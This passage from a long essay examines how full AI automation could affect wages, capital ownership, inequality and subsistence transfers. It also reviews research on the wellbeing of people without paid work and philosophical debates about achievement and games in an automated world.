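Here *L* is labour, including AI workers, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, *W* is land, and *A* is now the level of technology. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. If AI workers multiply faster than factories and railways, wages fall. Leaving land aside, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, ten times as many workers using the same capital would cut the wage by 60%. Even if labour and capital grow together, the fixed supply of land pushes wages down. Multiplying labour and capital by *m* multiplies the wage by *m*⁻ᶜ.

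The size of that last effect depends on *c*, which in this function is the share of income that goes to land. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the worldwide share of all natural resources at about 5%. With *c* = 0.05, wages would be about 29% lower in an economy with a thousand times as much labour and capital, and technological progress of 1% a year would make up the difference in 35 years. On these numbers, scarce land threatens wages only slowly. But the function holds the land share constant, and the share could change once machines need the land that people use for growing food. Trammell and Patel expect it to eventually approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

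Barnett argues that technological progress cannot keep wages up forever as machines multiply, because progress has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress stops, adding more machines lowers wages. In pre-industrial economies, wages could not stay below what workers needed to survive, because workers who could not feed themselves died and the resulting labour shortage pushed wages back up. With AI workers, wages could fall to the cost of running a machine, which may be well below the cost of feeding a person.

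He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two-in-three chance by 2125. The long-run argument is sound if its premises hold, but it doesn't establish when wages would fall that far. Because land earns only 5% of income, a wage crash by 2045 would more likely come from AI workers multiplying faster than the factories and railways they need.

### Who owns the machines

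Barnett distinguishes wages from welfare, and he expects most people to live comfortably on other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and say that full automation would probably make most people "vastly better off" even as wages collapsed. They wrote for Mechanize, a company with a commercial stake in automating work, but their reasoning is sound enough to take seriously. An economy that produces far more has more to pay out, although deciding who gets it is hard.

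Ownership is very unequal today. According to figures compiled by Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of publicly traded shares in 2023, the next 9% owned 39%, and the bottom half owned 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Poorer households with any wealth mostly own part of a house, which produces nothing that would be in greater demand in an automated economy.

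If all income came from shares and nobody's holdings changed, the average person in the bottom half would receive one-fiftieth of average income. In an economy ten times as rich, that would be a fifth of today's average, which is low but probably enough to survive on in a rich country. People with no wealth would receive nothing, however rich the economy became.

Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when machines need workers, building more machines makes workers scarcer, which raises wages and lowers the return on machines. Full automation would remove this effect. Inequality before redistribution would then settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95 (1 means one person gets everything),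 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The rich would probably still save more and earn higher returns, so inequality could rise further.

A family can fall further behind richer families and still have enough to live on. Suppose one family invests $1 million at 12% and another invests $10,000 at 10%, and neither touches the money for 50 years. The first ends up with about $289 million and the second with nearly $1.2 million. The first family now has almost 250 times as much as the second, up from 100 times, but both are rich. However, the second family could leave its money invested only if it had something else to live on. If it had to live on the $10,000, it would soon run out, and without wages it could not earn the money back. For this reason, Trammell and Patel suggest that a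 legal limit on how fast people can spend their capital might be necessary if there is no other redistribution.

Their main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated across the world because capital would move to wherever taxes were lowest. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the diagnosis and the remedy. He says capital could take all income only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or capital kept accumulating forever. It would keep accumulating only if its return always covered depreciation plus what savers demand for waiting. Rapid progress speeds up depreciation by making equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, the return must stay above 33% permanently. Albrecht thinks it more plausible that capital's share of income would rise to 60%, 70% or 80% and stop there. If labour's share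 fell from 60% to 20% while output tripled, total wages would be unchanged.

This is a fair challenge to the assumption, which Restrepo also makes, that machines multiply without limit. Albrecht is less convincing when he says that labour would be worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. In Restrepo's model, perfectly replaceable workers still earn what it would cost to replace them.

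Albrecht argues that workers would end up bearing a capital tax, because savers would respond by saving less, leaving fewer machines and lower wages. This objection is strong while most people live on wages, but much weaker once wages are a negligible part of income, because someone without a job has no pay to lose and may be living on the money the tax raises. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth. In a note added after publication, they say that a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, would avoid slowing growth in a simple model, although it would not stop capital from becoming concentrated.

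### What it would cost to keep everyone alive

Keeping people alive takes much less money than making them equal. Suppose the necessities of life cost 20% of average output per head. A government that gives everyone enough to buy them then transfers 20% of output. If output per head grows tenfold and necessities cost the same, the transfer falls to 2%. The table gives other combinations, with prices measured relative to goods in general.

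| Output per head | Necessities at half the price | Same price | Ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 10% | 20% | More than all output |
| Ten times today | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| A hundred times today | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |

The 20% is an assumption, and the right figure varies widely between countries, but the pattern does not depend on it. The transfer becomes a heavier burden only if the price of necessities rises faster than output. Food, housing and heating use more land and energy than most things people buy, so their prices could rise while almost everything else became cheaper. The payment would therefore have to follow the price of necessities, because one linked to a general price index might buy less food and shelter each year while appearing to keep up with the cost of living.

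A transfer of 2% of output would not require a global capital tax. Natural resources earn about 5% of income, and taxing land does not reduce its supply or drive it abroad. Trammell and Patel rightly consider such a tax too small to contain inequality, but it could more than pay for subsistence in the tenfold case. If scarce land made necessities more expensive, landowners would collect more rent, and the same tax could raise more. The dispute over capital taxes is therefore mostly about inequality, and much less about whether everyone could subsist.

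Poor countries are in a worse position. They have been catching up by combining imported machinery with cheap labour, and Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop once labour is no longer scarce. If a country owns few machines, its output doesn't grow, and necessities cost 60% of output per head, supporting everyone would leave 40% for everything else. Its people might depend on money from abroad, even though the world as a whole could easily afford to feed them. The table also leaves out whether any government would keep paying, which would depend on who holds power.

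### Whether excluded people could provide for one another

If machines took every job, the unemployed would still want haircuts, houses and food, and many of them would know how to provide these things. It seems unlikely that a baker and a builder would both starve for lack of customers when each could buy from the other. The unemployed could set up their own economy, with its own currency if necessary, and live about as well as people did before AGI. This would be like Restrepo's zone, except that people would move there because they had no choice.

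The baker and the builder would have their skills, but they would also need to own or pay for a field, fuel and tools. Outside the zone, a machine could produce far more from the same field. The field's owner could rent it to the machine's operator, so the baker and the builder would have to match that rent from what they could grow by hand. If they couldn't, the operator would get the land, even though both of them were willing to work it.

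Today the land itself is affordable. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, at around $920 an acre. A few families who sold their homes now could buy enough land for a small settlement, but the quarter of Americans without wealth could not buy any. If the price of pasture rose by 10% a year, after 24 years the same $411,000 would buy only about 40 acres. Owning the land outright would protect a settlement from rising rents, but not from taxes. A tax on land values, the same tax that could pay for everyone's subsistence, might force the settlers to sell unless the law exempted them.

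A small settlement would also struggle to make some of the goods it needs. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so a zone with a thousandth of the workers produces a thousandth of the output. That is roughly true of vegetables but not of antibiotics or microchips, which require large factories and long supply chains. A settlement of 5,000 people could not make its own insulin and would have to buy it from the machine economy, perhaps very cheaply. To pay for it, the settlers could sell their labour at the low wage that remained after automation, or handmade goods to customers who preferred them, but the most valuable thing they had to sell might be the land they lived on.

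## How people without paid work fare today

Many people doubt that they would live well in an economy without jobs, even if it could easily feed everyone. In a recent US poll, 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Economists and psychologists have spent decades studying the many people who already live without paid work.

Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) bring together much of this research in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*. They work at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI. They compare unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states to explain why some of these groups do so much better than others. They conclude that having a job matters less than whether people chose their situation, what else they have to do, and what those around them think of not working. They chose the studies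 using their own judgement rather than a fixed protocol, so another team might have chosen different ones.

### Losing a job

People without jobs are on average sicker and unhappier than people with them, but this does not show that losing a job harms people, because illness or depression may be why they lost their jobs. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* describes how researchers deal with this. They can follow the same people for years and compare each person with their own past, or they can study companies that shut down, since a closure takes away the jobs of healthy and sick workers alike.

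In *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, Browning and Heinesen (2011) studied closures in Denmark, where official records link every worker to a workplace and to any later hospital stay or death. They identified 33,070 men aged 20 to 60 who lost their jobs when a private firm closed between 1986 and 2002. All had worked full-time and been steadily employed in earlier years. They compared these men with men at firms that were not shrinking, using nearly 630,000 records weighted so that the two groups matched in age, education, earnings, past illness and many other respects.

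| Period, counting the year of the closure | Deaths per 1,000 men who lost their jobs | Deaths per 1,000 in the comparison group | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 3.6 | 2.0 | 84% |
| First 4 years | 13.7 | 10.1 | 36% |
| First 10 years | 40.2 | 34.2 | 17% |
| First 20 years | 116.7 | 105.6 | 10% |

The percentage falls as the men get older and more of them die of ordinary causes, but the number of extra deaths keeps growing, to about one for every hundred men after 20 years. If losing their jobs had only hastened deaths that were about to happen anyway, the gap would have closed. Chan and colleagues give slightly different figures from the journal version of the study, 79% in the year of job loss and 11% after 20 years, and describe the 11% as the extra risk that remained at that point. In the working paper, the corresponding 10% is the excess over the whole 20 years, and in the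 last five years the men's yearly death rate was only about 7% above the comparison group's.

Deaths from heart and circulatory disease more than doubled in the first year. Suicides and suicide attempts rose steeply for about three years, and more of the men were hospitalised or died because of drinking, mental illness and traffic accidents. Cancer deaths did not clearly increase. In Norway, Black, Devereux and Salvanes (2012) found in *Losing Heart?* that job loss damaged the heart health of both men and women, largely because those who lost their jobs smoked more.

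The long-term effect was larger in Pennsylvania. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) followed men who had lost long-held jobs there in the 1970s and 1980s, and estimated that their yearly risk of death was still 10–15% higher after 20 years. If that lasted for the rest of their lives, it would shorten their life expectancy by 1 to 1.5 years. Job loss also harms workers' families. *Study: Job displacement increases mortality risk*, from the Finnish research institute VATT, counted deaths among both workers and their partners, and estimated 115 extra deaths for every 10,000 displaced workers over 20 years.

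These studies all measure the harm of losing a job, which differs from the harm of not having one. The Danish figures include men who soon found other work, so the effect on those who didn't could be larger. But someone born after all jobs had been automated would never lose one, so these studies are not evidence that she would die early.

### A good day in an unsatisfying life

Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs. How they feel from hour to hour is a separate matter, and Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, measured both. They interviewed 366 full-time workers and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. Each person divided the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, and rated the strength of several good and bad feelings during each one from 0 to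 10. The score for the day's mood was

*M* = Σ *hⱼ* (*Pⱼ* − *Nⱼ*)

where *Pⱼ* is the average rating of the good feelings during episode *j*, *Nⱼ* is the average rating of the bad ones, and *hⱼ* is the share of the waking day that the episode took up.

The workers rated their lives as a whole at 7.1 out of 10 on average, and the unemployed rated theirs at 4.6. Their moods over the day were almost identical, at 4.23 and 4.24.

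Two differences between the groups cancelled out. The unemployed got less pleasure from almost everything they did, including meals, television and seeing friends. If the workers had kept their usual schedule but felt during each activity as the unemployed did, their mood score would have dropped by 0.45. But the unemployed gained 0.46 from how they spent their time, because they avoided work, which had the lowest mood score of anything the workers did, below commuting and housework. On Sundays, when most workers were also free, the workers felt better than the unemployed.

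The comparison is rough. Only about 15% of the unemployed people the interviewers approached took part, and those who did were on average six years younger than the workers and much less likely to have a degree. Their household income was also far lower, at €888 a month against €2,974, which could explain a good part of the gap in life satisfaction. Still, in *Time use, unemployment, and well-being*, Hoang and Knabe found much the same pattern in a nationally representative British survey from 2014–15. In a summary for SPSP, a society of psychologists, they conclude that unemployed people enjoy their days at least as much as workers do, but suffer when asked to reflect on their lives.

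Unemployed people enjoy their meals less than people with jobs do, but their free weekdays make up for it. If machines did all the work, everybody would have those free weekdays. Whether people would still enjoy meals less depends on why the unemployed do now. Worry about money might disappear if payments were generous, and shame might disappear if nobody had a job, but boredom might remain.

People seem to adapt less fully to unemployment than to many other changes. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* cites research in which people adapted completely to marriage but had not fully adapted to unemployment even after many years. Some of the damage may outlast the unemployment. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* followed 355 East Germans of the same age and found that those who had ever been unemployed were less satisfied at all 16 surveys than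 those who never had, even in 2016, when only 2% of the group were out of work. However, the people who kept their jobs may have been more contented to begin with. Chan and colleagues report that a US study using newer methods found no lasting effect, while a German study using the same methods found one that persisted for at least five years after people returned to work.

*Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2025) found that unemployment in Germany reduced life satisfaction most among people who thought they had little chance of another job. Those with good prospects were better off in some ways than when they were working, such as being more satisfied with their leisure. This is a bad sign for the first people to lose their jobs to machines for good, since they would have no prospect of another.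 The implications for people who had stopped wanting a job are less clear.

### What a job gives besides pay

The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that people work to earn a living but also get five things from work without intending to: time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a purpose shared with others. She thought that losing these latent benefits was the main reason unemployment is distressing. David Fryer argued instead that the main reason is lack of income, because people who are short of money cannot plan ahead or do much about their situation.

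If Fryer is right, a large enough payment would repair most of the damage from losing paid work to full automation, but if Jahoda is right, people could receive a comfortable income and still be miserable.

Chan and colleagues conclude that both explanations are needed, based partly on Creed and Macintyre's survey of unemployed Australians. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing in the survey. Status, time structure and shared purpose also helped predict it, but social contact and regular activity did not. The survey questioned people only once, so the link with financial strain could exist because people who already felt low worried more about money.

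Other research also finds, surprisingly, that Europeans who lose their jobs see their friends about as often as before, and sometimes more often. They give up clubs and expensive outings, mainly because they can no longer afford them. They also tend to mix with other unemployed people, perhaps to avoid being looked down on.

Several other findings support Fryer. When plants closed during the Great Recession, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who had stronger safety nets. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference to the Europeans. Within the United States, unemployment had a smaller effect on suicide in states that paid more generous benefits. Money does not explain the whole gap between Americans and Europeans, because they also have different attitudes to work, but such attitudes cannot as easily explain the difference between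 states.

Chan and colleagues nonetheless call purely material measures such as a universal basic income "valuable but highly insufficient". Their evidence supports "insufficient" better than "highly insufficient". If financial strain is the strongest single predictor of how unemployed people feel, removing it should help a great deal, even if they still lack status and structure. The Danish deaths show that a generous welfare state does not remove all the harm. But men who lose their jobs in Denmark usually lose earnings too, so their deaths don't show how people would fare if their income never fell.

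*The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (Lawes, Hetschko and Schöb, 2023) reports that evidence on how unemployment affects mood and purpose is scarce compared with the evidence on life satisfaction.

### People who could stop working

Lottery winners come close to a natural experiment because they get money by chance without losing their jobs. Chan and colleagues report that between 85% and 89% of winners kept working across several American and Swedish studies. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in today's money, which would pay about $16,000 a year at a 4% return, too little for most people to retire on. But in one American study the average prize was $7.2 million, and the winners who kept working had still won $5.2 million on average.

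Many winners changed how they worked. Some of the Swedes took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. Over a lifetime, winners spend around 11% of their unearned income on working less. Winners were more likely to keep working if their work was central to their identity or if they found it rewarding. Older winners were more likely to retire.

So most people with a job would keep it, in some form, without needing the money. The lottery winners who stayed already had colleagues, skills and a reputation at work, and they could now quit whenever they liked, which probably made the job more pleasant. But the lottery studies can't show how unhappy these winners would have been if the job had disappeared, because that would depend on whether they could find something else they liked as much.

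Most retirees manage well without paid work. More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, and this share has been stable for decades. The psychologist Mo Wang followed people through retirement and found that about 70% hardly changed in wellbeing, 25% declined and then recovered, and 5% improved steadily, often after leaving a job that had made them unhappy. He found no group that got worse and stayed worse. However, his samples included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so he may have missed some of those who did badly.

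Retirement can weaken a person's sense of purpose, but the average effect is small, and people who leave poorly paid or physically exhausting jobs often gain a sense of purpose. The evidence that retirement harms memory and reasoning is stronger. People whose memory is failing may retire early, so simply comparing retirees with workers would be misleading. Rohwedder and Willis instead used differences in countries' retirement policies, which do not depend on any one person's memory. They found that early retirement led to significant drops in cognitive ability, and later studies within the United States and Britain had similar results. The usual explanation is that people lose abilities they no longer use.

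Retirement is a limited guide to a world without work because it comes at the end of a working life. A retired electrician has forty years of work behind him, a pension that he and his neighbours think he has earned, and friends his age who are also free on weekdays. A twenty-year-old who has never had a job has none of these. She also has many more years to fill, and any decline in her abilities has longer to build up.

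Retirees can replace part of what they lose in little time. Among older people, volunteering is associated with greater life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose and better physical and cognitive health. Chan and colleagues report that these benefits appear with as little as one hour a week, and that more than two hours adds little. Healthy, cheerful people are more likely to volunteer, so volunteering probably doesn't cause all of the benefit. Volunteers gain more if they do a variety of things and feel appreciated. Hobbies, especially physical ones, also go with better mental health. Looking after grandchildren now and then tends to be good for people, but raising them full-time is often a strain, more so for grandfathers than for grandmothers.

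If an hour or two is enough, a society without jobs would not need to find forty hours of activity for everyone. But the finding comes from older people, most of whom have already had careers, and nobody has shown that it holds for young people.

### Jobs provided by the state

A government could also keep people in work that the market no longer needs. The Gulf states have used oil income to do something like this for their citizens. In 2001, most Gulf states employed over 60% of their national labour force in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Across Arab countries, public-sector employees report being happier and more satisfied than private-sector employees. Young people in the Gulf have often preferred to stay unemployed while waiting for a government job.

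These jobs offered higher pay, more security and lighter workloads than the private sector, and those advantages could be enough to explain why people liked them. The studies also compare one kind of employee with another, not employees with people who received the same money without working. They show that people can be content in state-provided jobs, but not that the work itself made them content. The jobs were also not entirely secure. After oil prices fell in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private work, but many were reluctant to accept private-sector pay or lacked the training.

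Better evidence comes from the United States during the Great Depression, when the Civilian Conservation Corps employed young men in conservation work such as planting trees. Chan and colleagues cite research by Aizer and others, who found that men who took part lived about a year longer, grew taller, and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes. Their wages did not improve in the short run, so an early evaluation would have missed the benefit. The same researchers found similar results in a 1990s randomised trial of Job Corps, a modern programme for young people.

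The young men in the Corps gained about a year of life, roughly what Sullivan and von Wachter thought a Pennsylvanian might lose along with his job. But the work alone probably didn't give them that year. They also grew taller, which digging ditches can't explain, so regular meals probably had a lot to do with it. In both American programmes, people also gained experience that helped them in later jobs, but that experience would be of little use if there were no later jobs.

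### Choosing not to work

Most retirees are satisfied and most unemployed people are not, although both groups live without a wage. Chan and colleagues think much of the difference comes from whether people chose to stop working. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they had to stop, because of poor health, a layoff or a relative who needed care. In several countries, these retirees report worse physical and mental health than those who retired willingly, even when researchers allow for differences in health, income and type of job. People who retire to spend time with their families or pursue their interests do not show the steep decline in mental health found among those who had to stop.

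Mothers show a similar pattern. In one American study, a mother's wellbeing depended less on whether she had a job than on whether her situation matched her wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted to work did worst, even compared with those who had to work for the money but would rather have been at home.

All of this evidence has the same weakness, because researchers cannot randomly assign whether people want to be in their situation. Whether a retirement was forced is a matter of opinion, and someone who is depressed may feel that she had no choice even if she decided freely. Adjusting for health helps only if the surveys measure health well. Choice probably still matters, since the pattern recurs in such different groups and countries, but its effect is probably smaller than a simple comparison suggests.

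Full automation would remove the choice to do work that the economy needs. On this evidence, it would be much harder on people who wanted such work than on those who didn't. A few generations later, very few people might want it. Like Sen's contented labourer, though, people might then be satisfied only because they had never known anything else.

### When the neighbours approve

The clearest evidence about social norms comes from unemployed people who become pensioners. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb followed unemployed Germans who reached retirement age. Their life satisfaction rose significantly, even though their income and daily routine hardly changed. A broader European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the early retirement age, again with no significant increase in government payments or social activity.

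Chan and colleagues think retiring helps unemployed people because it lifts a stigma. A man without a job at 60 is seen as having failed, but a few years later he is seen as retired. If his main problem had been a lack of daily structure or company, retiring should not have helped, because it gave him no more of either.

Besides escaping the stigma, people who retire no longer have to look for work. In Knabe and colleagues' German diaries, looking for work was the activity that unemployed people enjoyed least. But they spent an average of only 34 minutes a day on it, and about three-quarters of them had not done any the day before, so the time saved can explain only a small part of the improvement. No longer worrying about whether they would ever find a job might explain more.

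A review of 29 studies found that unemployment hurts more in countries where people more strongly expect one another to work. It also tends to hurt men more than women, probably because people judge men more by their jobs and fewer men have learned to value other roles, such as caring for children. Among Germans, living with a partner made unemployment worse for men and easier for women. If the harm depends so much on upbringing and expectations, some of it could disappear as these change.

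### Living on someone else's income

Without wages, most people would depend on payments that somebody else controlled. Spouses who live on a partner's earnings are in this position today, on a small scale. Their happiness seems to depend mostly on whether they wanted the arrangement, as with the mothers above, but they are vulnerable if it goes wrong.

Chan and colleagues cite research in which women with jobs were more likely than women without them to leave unhappy marriages. Having a job did not make happily married women more likely to leave. A wage gave women the ability to leave, which made no visible difference until they needed it. A survey of happily married couples could therefore record no harm from financial dependence.

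Among Americans who divorced after 50, women's standard of living fell by 45% on average, and men's by 21%. Many of the women had jobs by then, but they had spent years at home with children and their earnings never caught up. Dependence can also be distressing during a marriage. Husbands who rely entirely on their wives' earnings report more distress than those who contribute about half of the household income, though ideas about how a man should live may have as much to do with this as dependence itself.

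A dependent spouse still has options that people in a fully automated economy would lack. She can look for a job, and a court can order her husband to support her.

### Cash without conditions

In a basic income trial, people receive regular payments whether or not they work. Chan and colleagues exclude these trials, mainly because most participants still have to work. Even so, the trials are the most direct test of how an unconditional payment affects someone's life.

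In the largest American trial, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. Those who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and used much of that time for leisure. They felt less stressed and had less trouble affording food in the first year, but these gains had largely faded by the second, and their physical health did not clearly improve.

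In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month and let them keep the money if they found a job. They would have received roughly the same amount in basic unemployment benefit, so the trial tested the removal of conditions more than extra money. The recipients worked about six days a year more than other unemployed people, and in a survey they reported greater life satisfaction and less stress. However, fewer than a third of them answered the survey, and the more satisfied ones may have been more likely to reply.

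Both trials are evidence against the fear that people who receive money without conditions will stop working. But the payments were temporary, and anyone who left a good job for three years of $1,000 a month would have trouble getting it back. A payment for life might have a much larger effect on whether people work. It might also give them more peace of mind because they could plan around it, and Fryer thought the unemployed most needed to be able to plan. The Finnish results fit that idea, although the payments lasted only two years, which limited how far ahead people could plan.

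### If nobody had a job

Almost everyone in these studies lived among people who worked, which may have made unemployment harder to bear. In a British study, unemployed people suffered less when their partner, the other adults in their household or many people of their own sex in the region were also out of work. This was true even though high unemployment in a region usually makes it harder to find a job. If nobody had a job, lacking one would presumably carry no shame.

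Deaths follow the opposite pattern, as Browning and Heinesen found in Denmark, where losing a job raised the risk of death more when local unemployment was high. Having many unemployed people nearby may ease the shame of being out of work, while scarce jobs make the loss of income longer and more serious. If so, a society that had abolished jobs but paid everyone well could ease the shame without the loss of income. But nobody has observed such a society, and the Danish result is a reason for governments not to assume that hardship becomes easier simply because more people share it.

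The years before full automation might be worse than full automation itself. If machines replaced accountants and drivers long before nurses and electricians, those still working might wonder why the others did not retrain. Chan and colleagues expect people who lose their jobs under such uneven automation to feel the full pressure of the norm that people should work. Those still employed might be unhappier too, because high unemployment can make workers fear for their jobs or stay in ones they dislike.

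Once the nurses had stopped working too, the norm might fade, though perhaps only as the people who grew up with it died. The sense of being useful would be harder to replace. A retired teacher who spends two hours a week at a food bank is there because it is short of help, and the people she serves are grateful. If machines could stock the shelves and deliver the food better than she could, the food bank might still welcome her, but it would no longer need her help.

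## Purpose and achievement when machines do everything better

The retired teacher whose food bank no longer needs her might still enjoy her two hours there. She would get out of the house, see people she likes and go home in a good mood. If something has still gone wrong for her, it is that her work no longer achieves anything. Several philosophers worry that this could happen to everyone at once, and their worry amounts to a short argument:

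1. A good life includes achievement.
2. Achievement takes effort that makes a difference.
3. In a fully automated world, human effort makes no difference.
4. So a life in that world lacks part of what makes a life good.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is modest, because a life without achievement could still be better overall than most lives today if it were free of poverty, pain and early death. Each premise can also be doubted, including the claim that human effort would make no difference.

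### When effort has no point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what people would do with themselves if AI went well. He describes a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains how this goes beyond unemployment. Bostrom uses "shallow redundancy" for a world in which machines have taken all the jobs, and "deep redundancy" for one in which machines are also better at nearly everything people do for themselves and their families.

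Today even a billionaire has to exercise to get fit and study to learn Japanese. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that would condition her muscles while she slept. An AI that could edit her brain might teach her Japanese overnight. Parents might no longer need to raise their children themselves either, if a machine were better than any parent at changing nappies, teaching and comforting.

Even if machines did all the work an economy needs, people could still have to run to get fit and read to learn. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom explains that putting a skill directly into someone's brain would be extraordinarily hard. A machine would have to read the state of millions, billions or even trillions of synapses and work out what they encode. It would then have to find changes that added the new skill without damaging old ones or altering the person's character,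 and physically make them. Bostrom thinks this would take a mature superintelligence, and that until then the best way to change one's own mind is to read, think, talk and meditate. So effort would still make a difference to a person's body, knowledge and character for what might be a long time after the last job disappeared.

Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a "relatively superficial" problem. His solution is a leisure culture, which would educate people for hobbies, the arts, sport, nature and conversation rather than employment. Deep redundancy troubles him more. In the podcast interview *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), he compares practical necessities, such as earning the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. He asks whether people without such necessities would become "contented pleasure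 blobs".

The writer Calum Chace doubts that humanity will ever run out of problems, since every challenge it has met so far has revealed several new ones. He may be right, but if machines do everything better, they will also be better at solving the new problems, and people will have a part only if someone reserves one for them.

Bostrom offers what The Independent reports as "five rings of defence" against deep redundancy. People could still have pleasure. They could have richer experiences, perhaps with enhanced minds that let them appreciate quantum physics or natural beauty more deeply. They could do things for their own sake, and they could set themselves artificial goals, as climbers do on Everest. Finally, other people might want things from them that no machine could provide. Pleasure and rich experience would easily survive automation, but neither is an achievement, and whether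 achievement would survive depends on what counts as one.

### Whether an achievement has to be useful

"Making a difference" can mean having an effect or leaving people better off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose a woman carries a bucket of water home from a well, although her house has a tap. Her effort fills the bucket, but the household is no better off than if she had turned on the tap. If machines did everything better, human effort would still have effects, but it would be unnecessary in the same way.

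Achievement seems to require only that a person's effort bring about a result, even if something else could have brought it about. A helicopter landed on the summit of Everest in 2005, and nobody thinks less of the people who have climbed it since. Leibniz's calculus was a great achievement, even though Newton had already worked it out and mathematics would have had it without Leibniz. The philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about some result, and the result need not be useful. If she is right, the argument as stated fails. Human effort would make no difference only in the sense that machines could have produced the same results, and that doesn't rule out achievement.

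Developing a vaccine and solving a very hard crossword might take equal skill, but the vaccine saves lives, and most people would much rather have developed it. If an achievement is worth more when other people need the result, full automation would take away the most valuable achievements, because people could still do difficult things well but nothing important would depend on whether they did.

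This loss would begin at work. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation opens "achievement gaps". They model the idea on the better-known "responsibility gap". When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, it may be hard to find anyone who deserves the blame. Likewise, when a machine diagnoses a rare disease and a doctor signs the form, the patient recovers but the doctor has done little to deserve credit. Danaher and Nyholm look for ways to preserve some human achievement in automated workplaces, or to make the work meaningful in other ways.

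In his reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Daniel Tigard accepts that automation threatens achievement but thinks the talk of gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities and that the problem is much less worrying than claimed. The word "gap" seems to fit blame better than credit. Someone should answer for a death, and it is a problem if nobody can, but nobody needs to take credit for a correct diagnosis. If no person earned the credit, there is just less human achievement than before.

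It is also unclear whether partial automation reduces achievement overall. A robotic arm may let a surgeon perform operations that no surgeon could perform before, while a radiologist spends her days approving a program's conclusions. Under full automation, the surgeon would lose her role too. People could then achieve things at work only in jobs invented for that purpose, which nobody needed done and which would be a lot like games.

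### A life of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts. A player has a goal that makes sense apart from the game, such as getting a ball into a hole or being first across a line. She may use only the means the rules allow. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and a runner may not cut across the grass. And the player accepts the rules just because they make the game possible. A commuter is therefore playing a game if she takes a slow road to see whether she can beat yesterday's time, but not if she takes it because the fast one has flooded.

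Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply every good on request. Its people have no psychological troubles, so nobody needs comforting, and they already know everything worth knowing. He argued that they would have nothing left to do except play games. A man in this utopia could build a house with his own hands, but since he could have an identical one for the asking, he would be choosing an inefficient means for the sake of the activity. By Suits's definition, his carpentry would be a game. Suits took this as a reason to admire games, arguing that if people would spend their time on them once they had everything else, games must be part of what the rest of life is for.

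In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher develops this into a proposal. He welcomes the end of work, since he thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them, but he worries that automation will also cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. One response, which he calls the cyborg utopia, is for people to merge with technology to keep up with the machines. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people leave the running of the world to machines and pursue activities with low stakes, whether in a computer simulation or on an ordinary football pitch. He argues that much of what happens in a game is real even if the stakes are not. A footballer really becomes more skilful, he can be brave or generous, and his friendship with his teammates is as real as any other.

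Suits himself was uneasy about his utopia. Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, he imagines its inhabitants finding out that all their activities are games and concluding that such lives are hardly worth living. To feel better, they persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again.

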